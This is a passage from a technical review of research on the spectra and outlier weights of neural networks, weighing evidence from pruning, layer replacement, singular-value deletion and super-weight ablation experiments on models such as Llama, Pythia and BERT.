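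They tested this on LLaMA-7B with 70% of its weights deleted. They used an existing method, Wanda, to choose which weights to delete within each matrix, so only the division of deletions among blocks varied. OWL, an alternative rule, divides the deletions according to outliers in the activations, the numbers that flow through the network. Accuracy is the mean over seven tasks.

| How the deletions are divided | Perplexity | Accuracy |
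|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.68 | 60.1% |
| Equal share for every block | 85.77 | 36.7% |
| By total energy of the matrices | 59.82 | 37.6% |
| By energy relative to the largest direction | 41.24 | 39.7% |
| By activation outliers (OWL) | 24.57 | 43.4% |
| By $\alpha$ | 23.86 | 44.4% |

The improvement over equal shares is large and recurs across the LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models tested. The lead over OWL is small here, and OWL does better in a few of the other comparisons. So $\alpha$ carries information about how much pruning the different blocks of a model can take.

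It is less clear what that information is. Lu and colleagues report that early blocks typically have heavier tails, so their rule mainly reduces pruning at the start of the network. None of the seven rival rules they list uses depth alone. A rule that prunes early blocks less, regardless of their spectra, would be a good control and might do nearly as well.

### A statistical argument for spectral shape

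In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) try to explain why weights alone should predict performance. They split a network into its final weight matrix $W$ and everything before it, which turns each input into a list of features. The marginal likelihood, a standard statistical score for the features, is the probability of the training answers given these features, averaged over possible final matrices. Computing it normally requires the training data.

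Two assumptions remove the data. The network must reproduce its training answers exactly, and $W$ must be the smallest matrix that does so. $W$ then contains everything the score needs to know about the features, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on one dataset. With the best setting of the one free parameter, the negative logarithm of the score (the free energy, where lower is better) becomes

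$$F = \text{constant} + \frac12 \ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

For eigenvalues 9 and 1 the means are 5 and 3, and the second term is 0.26. For two equal eigenvalues it is zero.

In this formula, a heavier tail doesn't necessarily lower the free energy. Wilson and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues follow a particular heavy-tailed law with two shape parameters, and prove that the free energy is lowest at one particular ratio between them. At this ratio, increasing both parameters together lowers the free energy further. The arithmetic mean stays fixed (in the limiting case they analyse), so the geometric mean must rise, which means that the eigenvalues become more even. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues, which $\alpha$ doesn't measure. The derivation therefore supports the general idea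 that spectral shape is informative, but gives little direct support to $\alpha$ or to its range of 2 to 6.

Across a large collection of image classifiers, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71, stronger than for the older heavy-tail metrics. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each family, correlations at least this negative would occur about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5 even if free energy were unrelated to accuracy. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, so ranking them by parameter count might predict accuracy just as well.

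The assumptions fit language models badly. The derivation covers only the final layer and treats training as regression with zero error, but large language models usually don't fit their training data exactly. For these models, Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the formula, which they acknowledge isn't directly comparable between models of different widths. They found no correlation for vision transformers, or for models that randomly switch off features just before the final layer during training. They also needed test data to follow image classifiers over the course of training, because they had to set the free parameter using the point of lowest test error.

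### Replacing layers with random ones

Mason-Williams and colleagues challenge the link between $\alpha$ and performance with experiments. They build on a finding by Zhang, Bengio and Singer that some layers of a trained network are *robust*, meaning the network works almost as well after their weights are reset to their initial values or replaced with new random ones. Other layers are *critical*, and the same change ruins the network. If $\alpha$ measures what a layer contributes, it should change little when replacing a robust layer's weights does no harm, and it should distinguish robust layers from critical ones.

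They first trained 100 small networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average $\alpha$ was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. Then they replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with their initial values or with new random ones. Restoring the first layer's initial weights lowered accuracy by 39.9 percentage points, but doing the same to the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered it by less than 2. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Both treatments scattered $\alpha$ over a wide range, mostly far above 6, and the scatter looked much the same whether or not accuracy fell sharply. The rank correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy was −0.05.

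Untrained layers can also have an $\alpha$ that counts as good. Of 10,000 random 512 × 512 layers, 16.6% had an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6. The share was as high as 17.5% with other ways of drawing the random weights, but only about 6% to 8% for two other types of layer. This is a bigger problem for judging a single layer by its $\alpha$ than for judging a whole network, because six independent random 512 × 512 layers would all fall in the range only about once in 47,000 tries.

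The larger tests used four published models: the image classifiers ResNet34 and a vision transformer (ViT), and the language models GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large. The researchers replaced each layer with random weights ten times. The correlations between $\alpha$ and accuracy were 0.006, −0.036, −0.038 and −0.134, respectively. In ResNet34, many replaced layers had a "good" $\alpha$ even though the network's accuracy was close to chance. In ViT, $\alpha$ was far outside the "good" range, but accuracy barely fell.

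For Pythia-1B, whose initial weights are public, they tried both treatments. These are the averages over the blocks with fresh random weights. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Matrix replaced | Accuracy | $\alpha$ of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 4.8 (mean of trained layers) |
| Query, key and value together | 41.6% | 33.6 |
| Attention output | 42.4% | 23.4 |
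| First feed-forward matrix | 32.2% | 29.3 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 41.0% | 22.6 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues count most of these as cases where the model kept its function, which is generous, because the model lost between 5 and 15 percentage points. None of the replacements had been trained, and $\alpha$ correctly reflected this, since none scored between 2 and 6. The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that $\alpha$ reflects whether training has shaped a matrix but not how much the model needs it.

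Another experiment tested whether a good $\alpha$ is necessary. The researchers trained small networks while holding the singular values fixed, so only the singular vectors could change. Accuracy was similar whether $\alpha$ was held between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. It was about 90% in the last case, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training.

### Changing the spectrum without changing the function

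In a network with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, we can multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10 without changing any output. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this to rule out any measure of a layer that depends on the overall size of its weights. This objection doesn't affect $\alpha$, which depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

Attention allows changes that do alter the ratios. Without position information, the score for two tokens depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$. Let both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and multiply the query matrix by diag(10, 0.1) and the key matrix by its inverse:

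$$W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_Q'^T W_K' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every attention score is unchanged, but the singular values of each matrix have gone from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1. The dominant direction is now the first coordinate in the query matrix and the second in the key matrix, although the two coordinates matter equally to the model.

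The same rescaling can create outliers in random matrices. Suppose a head's query and key slices are 128 × 4,096 matrices of random entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the bulk of each spectrum runs from about 53$\sigma$ to 75$\sigma$. If we multiply one row of the query slice by 10 and another by 0.1, and multiply the matching rows of the key slice by 0.1 and 10, each slice has one singular value near 640$\sigma$ and one near 6$\sigma$. These are clear outliers on both sides of the bulk, although neither slice contains anything learned. Liu shows more generally that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two factors leaves their product unchanged but can change the spectrum of either factor arbitrarily.

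Rotary position embeddings, which Llama and many other recent models use, restrict this freedom. They group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on $q^T R\,k$, where $R$ is a rotation set by the distance between the tokens, so a change to the matrices must preserve the score for every such rotation. The change above does not. For example, if $q = (1, 0)$, $k = (0, 1)$ and $R$ is a quarter turn, the score is −1 before the change. Afterward $q$ is $(10, 0)$, $k$ is $(0, 10)$ and the score is −100.

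We can still stretch both coordinates of a pair by the same factor, for instance with diag(10, 10, 0.1, 0.1) on two pairs. A head 128 numbers wide then has 64 free factors instead of an arbitrary 128 × 128 matrix. These factors can still create outliers, but only in pairs. A head's value and attention output matrices have no rotation between them, so they keep the original freedom.

### Comparing models that were trained alike

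Training favours some of these equivalent versions over others. Weight decay penalises the energy of the matrices, which rises from 4 to 200 in the 2 × 2 example, so ordinary training would counteract that change. Models that share an architecture, an initialisation and a training procedure may therefore reach similar versions, and $\alpha$ could track their quality even though it isn't a property of the function they compute. The replacement experiments don't exclude this, because they used matrices that no training run produced. They are evidence against a universal "good" range of $\alpha$, and against the idea that a good $\alpha$ causes good performance.

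Even within one family, heavier is not always better. Liu found that test error neither rose nor fell consistently as the tail became heavier.

To locate important layers, the $\alpha$ of a *trained* layer should predict the damage from replacing it. The correlations that Mason-Williams and colleagues report use the $\alpha$ of the replacement instead. Their averages for the small digit networks allow a rough check, though it covers only six layers of different shapes. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights did by far the most damage, and that layer had the highest $\alpha$, 4.8. The three most robust layers had values between 4.1 and 4.2. The AlphaPruning rule would have removed the most weights from the first layer.

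## Experiments that remove the largest singular values

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on its largest singular values is to delete them. This usually does more damage than deleting the same number of smaller ones, but it also changes the weight matrix more. A convincing experiment has to separate the importance of a singular direction from the size of its singular value, and the experiments so far differ mainly in how well they do this.

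### Removing a tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues ran the simplest version of this experiment on the 410-million-parameter Pythia. They ranked the singular values of each matrix and split them into ten groups of equal size. They then zeroed one group in every matrix of a given type, such as the query matrices, across all blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity on a corpus of books. Because the groups are the same size, differences between their effects can't be due to the number of singular values removed.

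Removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity a lot for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did less damage. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values mattered much, which fits how closely their spectra follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.

In the up and down projections, by contrast, removing the bottom tenth of singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. The bottom tenth always has the least energy, so size can't explain the result. Staats and colleagues point to the shape of these matrices. In a square matrix of noise, the bottom tenth holds less than 0.1% of the energy, so deleting it changes almost nothing. Pythia's feed-forward matrices are four times as long as they are wide. In a noise matrix of that shape, the bottom tenth holds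 about 3% of the energy, enough for training to make some directions weaker than others. Deleting a direction should be harmless if training weakened it only to suppress it, so the damage suggests that the model uses the weak signal that remains.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which deletes the smaller singular values of matrices in selected layers. This raised scores on some factual and reasoning tests without further training, which made small singular values look expendable. That earlier result can be consistent with the one from Staats and colleagues, who edited every block rather than selected layers. A model can also improve on one test while its perplexity on books gets worse. Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. LASER keeps the largest singular values,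 so it doesn't test what they do.

How a network learned also affects whether its small singular values matter. Staats and colleagues trained one small image classifier normally and another in the lazy regime described earlier. The normal network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values in three layers had almost no effect on the normal network but clearly hurt the lazy one.

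### Removing everything above the edge

When Dewage and colleagues removed every spectral outlier from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, HellaSwag accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.6% and MMLU from 62.7% to 26.9%. Their rule flags about 37% of the singular values in many matrices as outliers, far more than the term suggests, so these drops are weaker evidence that outliers matter than they first appear.

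The reason is how they estimate the noise. If $\gamma$ is the long side of the matrix divided by the short side, their estimate of the noise variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{median}(s_i^2)}{1+\gamma}.$$

With the standard formula for the edge, a singular value then counts as an outlier if

$$s_i^2 > \hat\sigma^2(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2 = \text{median}(s_i^2)\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2}{1+\gamma}.$$

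For a square matrix, $\gamma = 1$ and the cut-off is twice the median squared singular value. If the matrix is pure noise, scaled so that the true edge of its singular values is 2, the median squared singular value is 0.65. The cut-off is then 1.31 for squared singular values, or 1.14 for singular values. About 31% of the singular values exceed it, although the matrix contains nothing learned.

The same calculation for the shapes in Llama 3 8B gives a baseline for the reported counts:

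| Matrix | Flagged, average per matrix | Flagged in pure noise | Energy of flagged values | The same in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,535 of 4,096 | about 1,290 | 90% | 72% |
| Attention output | 1,490 of 4,096 | about 1,290 | 86% | 72% |
| Key | 341 of 1,024 | about 140 | 75% | 25% |
| Value | 219 of 1,024 | about 140 | 43% | 25% |

The baseline assumes the standard edge, and the reported counts support that assumption. In the square matrices of all eleven models, the rule flags between 33% and 39% of the singular values, slightly more than the 31% it would flag in noise. The trained matrices have more energy at the top of the spectrum than noise would, but most of the flagged values in a query matrix are flagged because the cut-off is low. The Mistral experiment deleted about a third of all the singular values in the attention matrices, which is closer to removing the top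 three of Staats and colleagues' tenths at once than to removing a few outliers.

The low cut-off also undermines one of the paper's architectural observations. The average value matrix has 1,392 flagged values in LLaMA-2-7B but only 219 in Llama 3 8B, a sixfold drop that Dewage and colleagues attribute to grouped-query attention. Grouped-query attention makes the value matrix a quarter as long in one dimension. For pure noise, this change of shape alone would reduce the count about ninefold, from 1,290 to 140. The drop is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores what it has learned.

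Their most surprising result came from deleting 7,013 randomly chosen singular values *below* the cut-off from the value matrices of Llama 3 8B, about 219 per matrix. MMLU accuracy fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is what guessing would give, and was just as low in all four subject groups. HellaSwag fell from 82.1% to 64.9% and PIQA only from 81.2% to 77.9%. By contrast, deleting 47,676 such values from the attention output matrices lowered MMLU only to 60.6%.

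The shape of the value matrices may again be part of the explanation. A random matrix of that shape has no singular values near zero, so even a typical bulk direction passes on a substantial signal. Judging by the energy shares in the paper, the deletion removed about 15% of the energy of the value matrices, compared with about 8% for the attention output matrices. That twofold difference seems too small to explain a loss of 41 points in one case and 5 in the other. Each value head in this model also serves four query heads, which could multiply the damage. Dewage and colleagues didn't average over several random selections, so the result may also reflect an unlucky selection. They also didn't test deleting only the flagged singular values of the value matrices, so we can't tell which part of that spectrum matters more.

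When Dewage and colleagues zeroed outlier *weights* in the same model, one matrix type at a time, the value matrices appeared least important. MMLU accuracy fell to 44.2% for the key matrices, 48.8% for the query matrices and 61.2% for the value matrices. The ranking of the matrix types therefore depends on the kind of deletion.

### Why equal numbers make a weak control

To compare two deletions fairly, we need to know how much each one disturbs the network. If we delete a set $D$ of singular directions, the output for an input $x$ changes by $-\sum_{i \in D} s_i (v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$. The vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the average squared size of the change is

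$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2\big] = \sum_{i \in D} s_i^2\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[(v_i \cdot x)^2\big].$$

Matching by count equalises the number of terms in this sum, but the terms can still differ greatly because each contains the square of a singular value. Matching by energy equalises the total of the $s_i^2$, which would make the two sums equal if the inputs had no preferred direction. Real inputs do have preferred directions, and the largest singular directions tend to line up with them. Deleting the largest directions therefore disturbs the output more than deleting others with the same total energy. A stricter control matches the change in the activations.

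Dewage and colleagues compared deleting the flagged singular values with deleting the same number at random from below the cut-off. In LLaMA-2-7B, the flagged values hold about 83% of an attention matrix's energy on average, while the random deletions remove only about 9%. Because the control removes about one-ninth as much energy, we should expect it to do less damage even if large and small directions were equally useful for their size.

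Even this weak control substantially reduced MMLU accuracy. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 20.8 to 7.9 points above guessing, losing more than 60% of its measurable ability. In LLaMA-1-7B, a deletion three quarters as large relative to the number of flagged values lowered HellaSwag by only 0.7 points, but MMLU fell from 35.2% to 29.2%. Dewage and colleagues conclude that knowledge-intensive tasks rely on information spread more widely across the spectrum.

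Deleting smaller singular values could not have provided an energy-matched control. In LLaMA-2-7B, all the singular values below the cut-off hold only about 17% of the energy, far less than the 83% removed with the largest ones. Matching the energy would require changing the matrix in some other way or deleting fewer of the largest singular values.

### Deleting two directions per head

In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted only the top 1% of singular directions, rounded up, from each attention head's query and key matrices. A head in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 directions, so this removed two from each head's slice of a matrix. They did this in layers 16 to 24, which they chose from the weights before testing the model. A layer qualified if it had a heavy tail (an exponent below 2.5) and an unusually high ratio of energy at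 the top of the spectrum to energy at the bottom.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 32.7%. When the model sampled five answers to each question and took the most common one, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 42.5%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.10. The study is a preprint from September 2026 that no other group has replicated.

A small loss of accuracy at each step can explain the large drop in overall accuracy, even though perplexity barely rises. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has to get every step right, an accuracy of 57.8% corresponds to 94.7% per step, and 32.7% to 89.4% per step. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and few tokens in an encyclopedia article depend on such a calculation. Low perplexity after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a model can still do long tasks.

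Accuracy fell steadily as the edit got stronger. When Shihab and colleagues multiplied the top singular values by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of deleting them, GSM8K accuracy was 53.9%, 46.8% and 38.6%, respectively. Since even mildly weakening the same directions has an effect, the drop is less likely to come from a numerical fault in the editing procedure.

### What each control rules out

Although the deletion removes few directions, it isn't small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of directions hold 37.6% of the energy, and the figure for the four models in the study ranges from 31% to 41%. Shihab and colleagues therefore compared the deletion with several other edits. These are the results for Llama, averaged over GSM8K and four other benchmarks, on which the intact model scored 57.9:

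| Edit | What it has in common with the deletion | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top 1% of directions | | 22.8 |
| Delete the bottom 1% | number of directions | 0.6 |
| Subtract the same strengths along random directions | number and energy of the changed directions | 3.1 |
| Add noise outside the top directions | size of the activations and variance of the attention scores | 3.5 |
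| Delete the top 1% and add their strengths back along random directions | learned directions removed | 7.0 |

Deleting the bottom 1% of directions shows only that the number of directions removed doesn't explain the damage from deleting the top 1%. The bottom 1% hold at most 0.071% of the energy, less than a five-hundredth of what the top 1% hold, so almost any result would have been consistent with the top directions mattering only because they are larger.

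The random-direction control is much stronger. Shihab and colleagues took the singular values they had deleted, attached them to random pairs of directions, and subtracted the result from the original matrix. This change has the same singular values as the deletion, and therefore the same energy and maximum strength. The control shows that a change of this size in an arbitrary direction does little harm.

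However, subtracting a random matrix as a control adds noise without removing the learned directions. The deletion reduces the energy of a typical matrix to about 62% of the original, while the control raises it to about 138%, because random directions barely overlap with the existing ones. A network might tolerate extra noise better than a loss of signal. To test whether the loss of energy caused the drop in accuracy, Shihab and colleagues multiplied the remaining singular values by about 1.24 after the deletion. GSM8K accuracy was then 31.9%, slightly worse than without this correction, so restoring the overall energy doesn't help.

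The noise control tests whether the deletion harms the model only by changing the scale of its activations. Shihab and colleagues generated random noise outside the top directions and chose its strength so that the activations and attention scores varied about as much as they did after the deletion. The typical mismatch was 1.8% for the activations and 2.6% for the scores. If the match is that close, the scale of the activations can't explain the damage. But it is unclear how increasing the noise could produce such a close match, because deleting the strongest directions would normally make attention scores vary less, while adding independent noise would make them vary more.

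The last edit in the table, which deletes the learned directions and adds strong random ones, is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Shihab and colleagues consider it evidence that the orientation of the learned directions matters, because it did more damage than subtracting random directions alone. But if the model depends on the learned directions, this edit should do at least as much damage as only deleting them, and the drop is less than a third as large. Perhaps strong random directions restore something generic that attention needs, such as a few very high scores. If so, part of the 22.8-point drop from deletion alone comes from losing strong directions, regardless of what they had learned.

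Across four models and five benchmarks, deleting the top directions did more damage than deleting random ones in all 20 comparisons. Eighteen of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exceptions were Mistral on MMLU (4.2 points) and Phi-3-Mini on a set of science questions (3.5 points). Shihab and colleagues used the same five sets of random directions throughout, and their intervals account only for the choice of test questions. Other random directions could give somewhat different results, but gaps of 20 points or more are unlikely to disappear.

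They also deleted the bottom half of the spectrum, which left GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged at 57.9%. Accuracy rose to 58.5% only when they rescaled the remaining singular values. That increase is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't support the idea that removing small singular values improves reasoning. This doesn't contradict LASER's results, which came from other models and layers.

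### Product and factor surgery

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^T R W_K$, where $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Deleting the largest singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately (factor surgery) can therefore have a very different effect from deleting the largest singular values of the product (product surgery).

Leave out the rotation and take $W_Q = W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, so that the product is diag(4, 1). Deleting the largest singular value of each factor leaves diag(0, 1) in both, and the product becomes diag(0, 1). Product surgery gives the same result. Now consider an equivalent head with

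$$W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is still diag(4, 1), so this head produces exactly the same scores. But the query matrix's largest singular value now belongs to the second coordinate, and the key matrix's largest belongs to the first. Deleting both leaves a product of zero, and the head can no longer distinguish any tokens. Deleting the largest singular value of the product instead still leaves diag(0, 1). Rotary embeddings restrict this kind of rescaling but don't prevent it.

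Product surgery therefore gives the more meaningful answer, but there is no single product to edit. The rotation gives a different matrix for each distance between tokens, while the model stores only one query matrix and one key matrix. Shihab and colleagues tried three ways around this:

- Average the product over many pairs of tokens, delete its top directions, and use the result in place of normal attention. The average score for Llama fell from 57.9 to 30.6. This also removes the model's information about position, so they don't count the drop as evidence about the top directions.
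- Delete the top directions of the two factors separately. The score fell to 35.1. This is the main experiment described above.
- Search for changes to the two factors that come as close as possible to deleting the top directions of the product, over many distances at once. The search could use no more directions or energy than the separate deletions. The score fell to 32.4.

In Llama, 52% of the change that separate deletions made to the product lay within the product's top directions, compared with 79% for the targeted search. These shares fell as the distance between tokens grew, from 56% to 47% for separate deletions and from 83% to 74% for the targeted search. The typical largest angle between the changed directions and the intended ones was 38.5 degrees for separate deletions, 22 degrees for the targeted search and 72.5 degrees for random directions.

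So factor surgery in this model does considerably affect the product's largest singular components, and an edit that targets them more accurately does slightly more damage. The same order appeared in all four models. But the share measures only the direction of the change, so even a tiny change in the right direction could score highly. The tables comparing the edits don't show how completely either edit reproduced the intended deletion.

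Covering more of the target adds less damage than the paper's statistical model predicts. From many individual measurements, Shihab and colleagues estimate that each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of the target an edit covers adds 6.8 points of damage. Going from 52% to 79% should then add about 18 points, but the score fell by only another 2.7. Either the damage levels off once an edit covers about half of the target, or the estimate mostly reflects other differences between the edits.

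### What the deleted directions do

Shihab and colleagues offer an explanation of why a few strong query-key directions should matter. Attention works well when a token can pick out the few earlier tokens it needs, which requires a few scores to stand far above the rest. The usual measure of such extremes is kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. For tokens at a fixed distance, they prove that

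$$\text{kurtosis of the scores} \ge 3 + \frac{(1-\eta)\,c}{\Lambda^2\, r_2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4}.$$

Here $s_k$ are the singular values of the product, and $r_2$ is an effective number of directions. Two equal singular values give $r_2 = 2$, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.2, because one direction dominates. The constants $c$, $\Lambda$ and $\eta$ describe how the inputs vary along these directions. The bound holds only if $c$ is positive and $\eta$ is less than 1, and both conditions have to be checked on real text.

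The theorem only weakly supports the explanation. It gives a useful bound in seven of the nine edited Llama layers, and a typical value there is 3.17, barely above the Gaussian value. The measured effects of the deletion are more informative. On 400 problems, kurtosis fell by 31% and the selected heads spread their attention more evenly. The share of attention on tokens relevant to the problem fell by 18 percentage points. Variable-binding errors, in which the model assigns a number to the wrong person or quantity, became the main error in 33% of the answers, up from 12%. Arithmetic errors rose only from 20% to 24%. The annotators didn't know which answers came from the edited model.

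This pattern fits the idea that the model looks up the wrong number and then calculates correctly with it. It doesn't show that less focused attention causes the wrong lookups, because the deletion changes everything at once and Shihab and colleagues didn't vary the steps separately.

Other parts of the model also have top directions that matter for these benchmarks. Deleting the top 1% from the value and attention output matrices lowered GSM8K accuracy by 14.7 points, and doing the same in the feed-forward matrices lowered it by 17.2. Deleting all of them together lowered accuracy by 32.4 points and raised perplexity by 0.22. The edits removed different amounts of energy, so these figures can't be used to rank the components.

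Some of the numbers also need checking. In one table, the query-key deletion lowers Llama's MMLU score by 13.8 points, but another table implies a drop of 26.9 points for what appears to be the same edit. When Shihab and colleagues edited one layer at a time, editing an even-numbered layer always did more damage than editing the odd-numbered layers beside it, by up to 14 points. All of Llama's blocks have the same design, so this regular pattern has no obvious explanation. Neither problem directly affects the main GSM8K result, but both make independent replication more important.

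Shihab and colleagues conclude that the edit isn't specific to reasoning and may affect any task that requires a model to retrieve a value and keep it attached to the right name. Among the broader tests, accuracy on long-context coreference, where the model has to keep track of who or what each expression refers to, fell by 11.8 points, from 73.6% to 61.8%. Two other tests seem to support the link to reasoning in the study's title, since accuracy fell by only 3.5 points at following explicit instructions and by 1.9 on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to in a short text.

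The coreference test is described as non-mathematical, but it was generated from GSM8K problems by swapping names and numbers. It may therefore measure much the same skill as GSM8K, and a test built from ordinary stories could give a different result. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the deleted directions matter specifically for maths problems or for tracking names and values in any long text.

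## Single outlier weights that a whole model depends on

Deleting a singular direction changes nearly every weight in a matrix by a small amount. Some models also fail when researchers zero only a few dozen parameters, or even one. These parameters are usually large, but they often aren't the largest, and zeroing the largest ones can have no effect.

### Two coordinates in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found an early case in BERT and its relatives, which learn by filling in missing words. Each block in these models ends with layer normalisation. This step rescales the block's output numbers to mean zero and variance one, then multiplies each by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias:

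$$y_i = \gamma_i \hat x_i + \beta_i.$$

Setting $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to zero removes coordinate $i$ from the block's output. BERT-base has 12 blocks, so removing one coordinate throughout the model means zeroing 24 of its roughly 110 million parameters.

In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, zeroing the 24 parameters of the most damaging coordinate raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Zeroing the 48 parameters of two coordinates raised it to 7.85, an almost fourfold increase that is described in the paper's text as the effect of 24 parameters, although its table shows that it takes 48. Zeroing the same number of parameters at randomly chosen coordinates left the loss at about 2.0. A loss of 1.99 means the model typically gives the missing word a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 7.85 means about 0.04%.

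Zeroing large parameters does the most damage when they are at the same coordinate in many blocks. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both the scaling factor and the bias were far from average in many blocks, and found two in BERT-base. Zeroing the 48 parameters at those coordinates raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 parameters chosen by the size of the bias, wherever in the model it occurred, raised the loss to 3.42, and choosing them by the size of the scaling factor raised it to 2.74.

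BERT models fine-tuned for a task depend on the two coordinates but don't need them to learn the task. After fine-tuning, removing one coordinate lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 2.2 on a test of grammaticality, while removing the other lowered the scores by 4.4 and 22.2. These differences suggest separate functions, but when the researchers removed both coordinates before fine-tuning, the model scored within 3 points of the intact one on every task.

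### How one weight affects the whole model

The super weights of larger language models are more extreme, because a whole model can depend on a single entry of a down projection. The entry's effect depends on its input as well as its size. A weight of 2 with an input of 500 adds 1,000 to the output, while a weight of 5 with an input of 0.1 adds only 0.5.

Yu and colleagues therefore search for extreme activations instead of extreme weights:

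1. Run the model on one prompt and record the largest input and output of every down projection.
2. Find a layer where both are extreme. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, where one input and one output stand far above the rest.
3. Take the weight that connects them as the candidate.
4. Zero it and repeat until the extreme activations have largely disappeared.

Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

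Later blocks add to the residual stream without erasing this extreme output, so the "super activation" stays at the same coordinate and almost the same size through the rest of the network. Zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B shrinks this activation by 75%. It also makes common function words and punctuation more likely. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

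The main experiment compares this one weight with the 7,000 largest other weights. Accuracy is the mean over seven tasks, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Edit to Llama-7B | Accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| Zero the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Zero the super weight | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
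| Zero the super weight, restore the super activation | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

The contrast is large, though smaller than the paper's abstract claims. Perplexity rises about 214-fold rather than a thousandfold, and accuracy stays somewhat above the roughly 29% expected from guessing.

The 7,000 other weights are a good control for size, since some of them are larger than the super weight. The experiment therefore shows that size alone doesn't make a weight important. But most of these weights probably multiply ordinary inputs, so they don't control for the disturbance to the network. This means the experiment can't show whether the model needs this weight in particular or would fail after any equally large change to its activations.

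The last row of the table tests whether the super weight works only through the super activation. Yu and colleagues report that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure is doubtful because two of the seven restored scores, for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to the second decimal place. No other task comes close to full recovery, so this looks like a copying error. Without these two tasks, the recovery is 31%. Restoring the activation also undoes only about a tenth of the rise in log-perplexity. Much of the damage must therefore come from something other than the loss of the super activation. The super weight may also contribute to the same coordinate for tokens that don't carry the super activation.

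### Searching by size and searching by activation

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in ten models. In five, they zeroed coordinates that they credit to Yu and colleagues, and all five collapsed. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections, and nothing happened. Here are seven of the ten:

| Model | How they chose the weights | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
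|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published coordinates (2) | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | published coordinates (6) | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | published coordinates (1) | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | published coordinates (3) | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | largest weights (2) | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | largest weights (2) | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
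| Gemma-2-9B-it | largest weights (2) | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

(The list that Yu and colleagues published doesn't include Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear where its three coordinates came from.)

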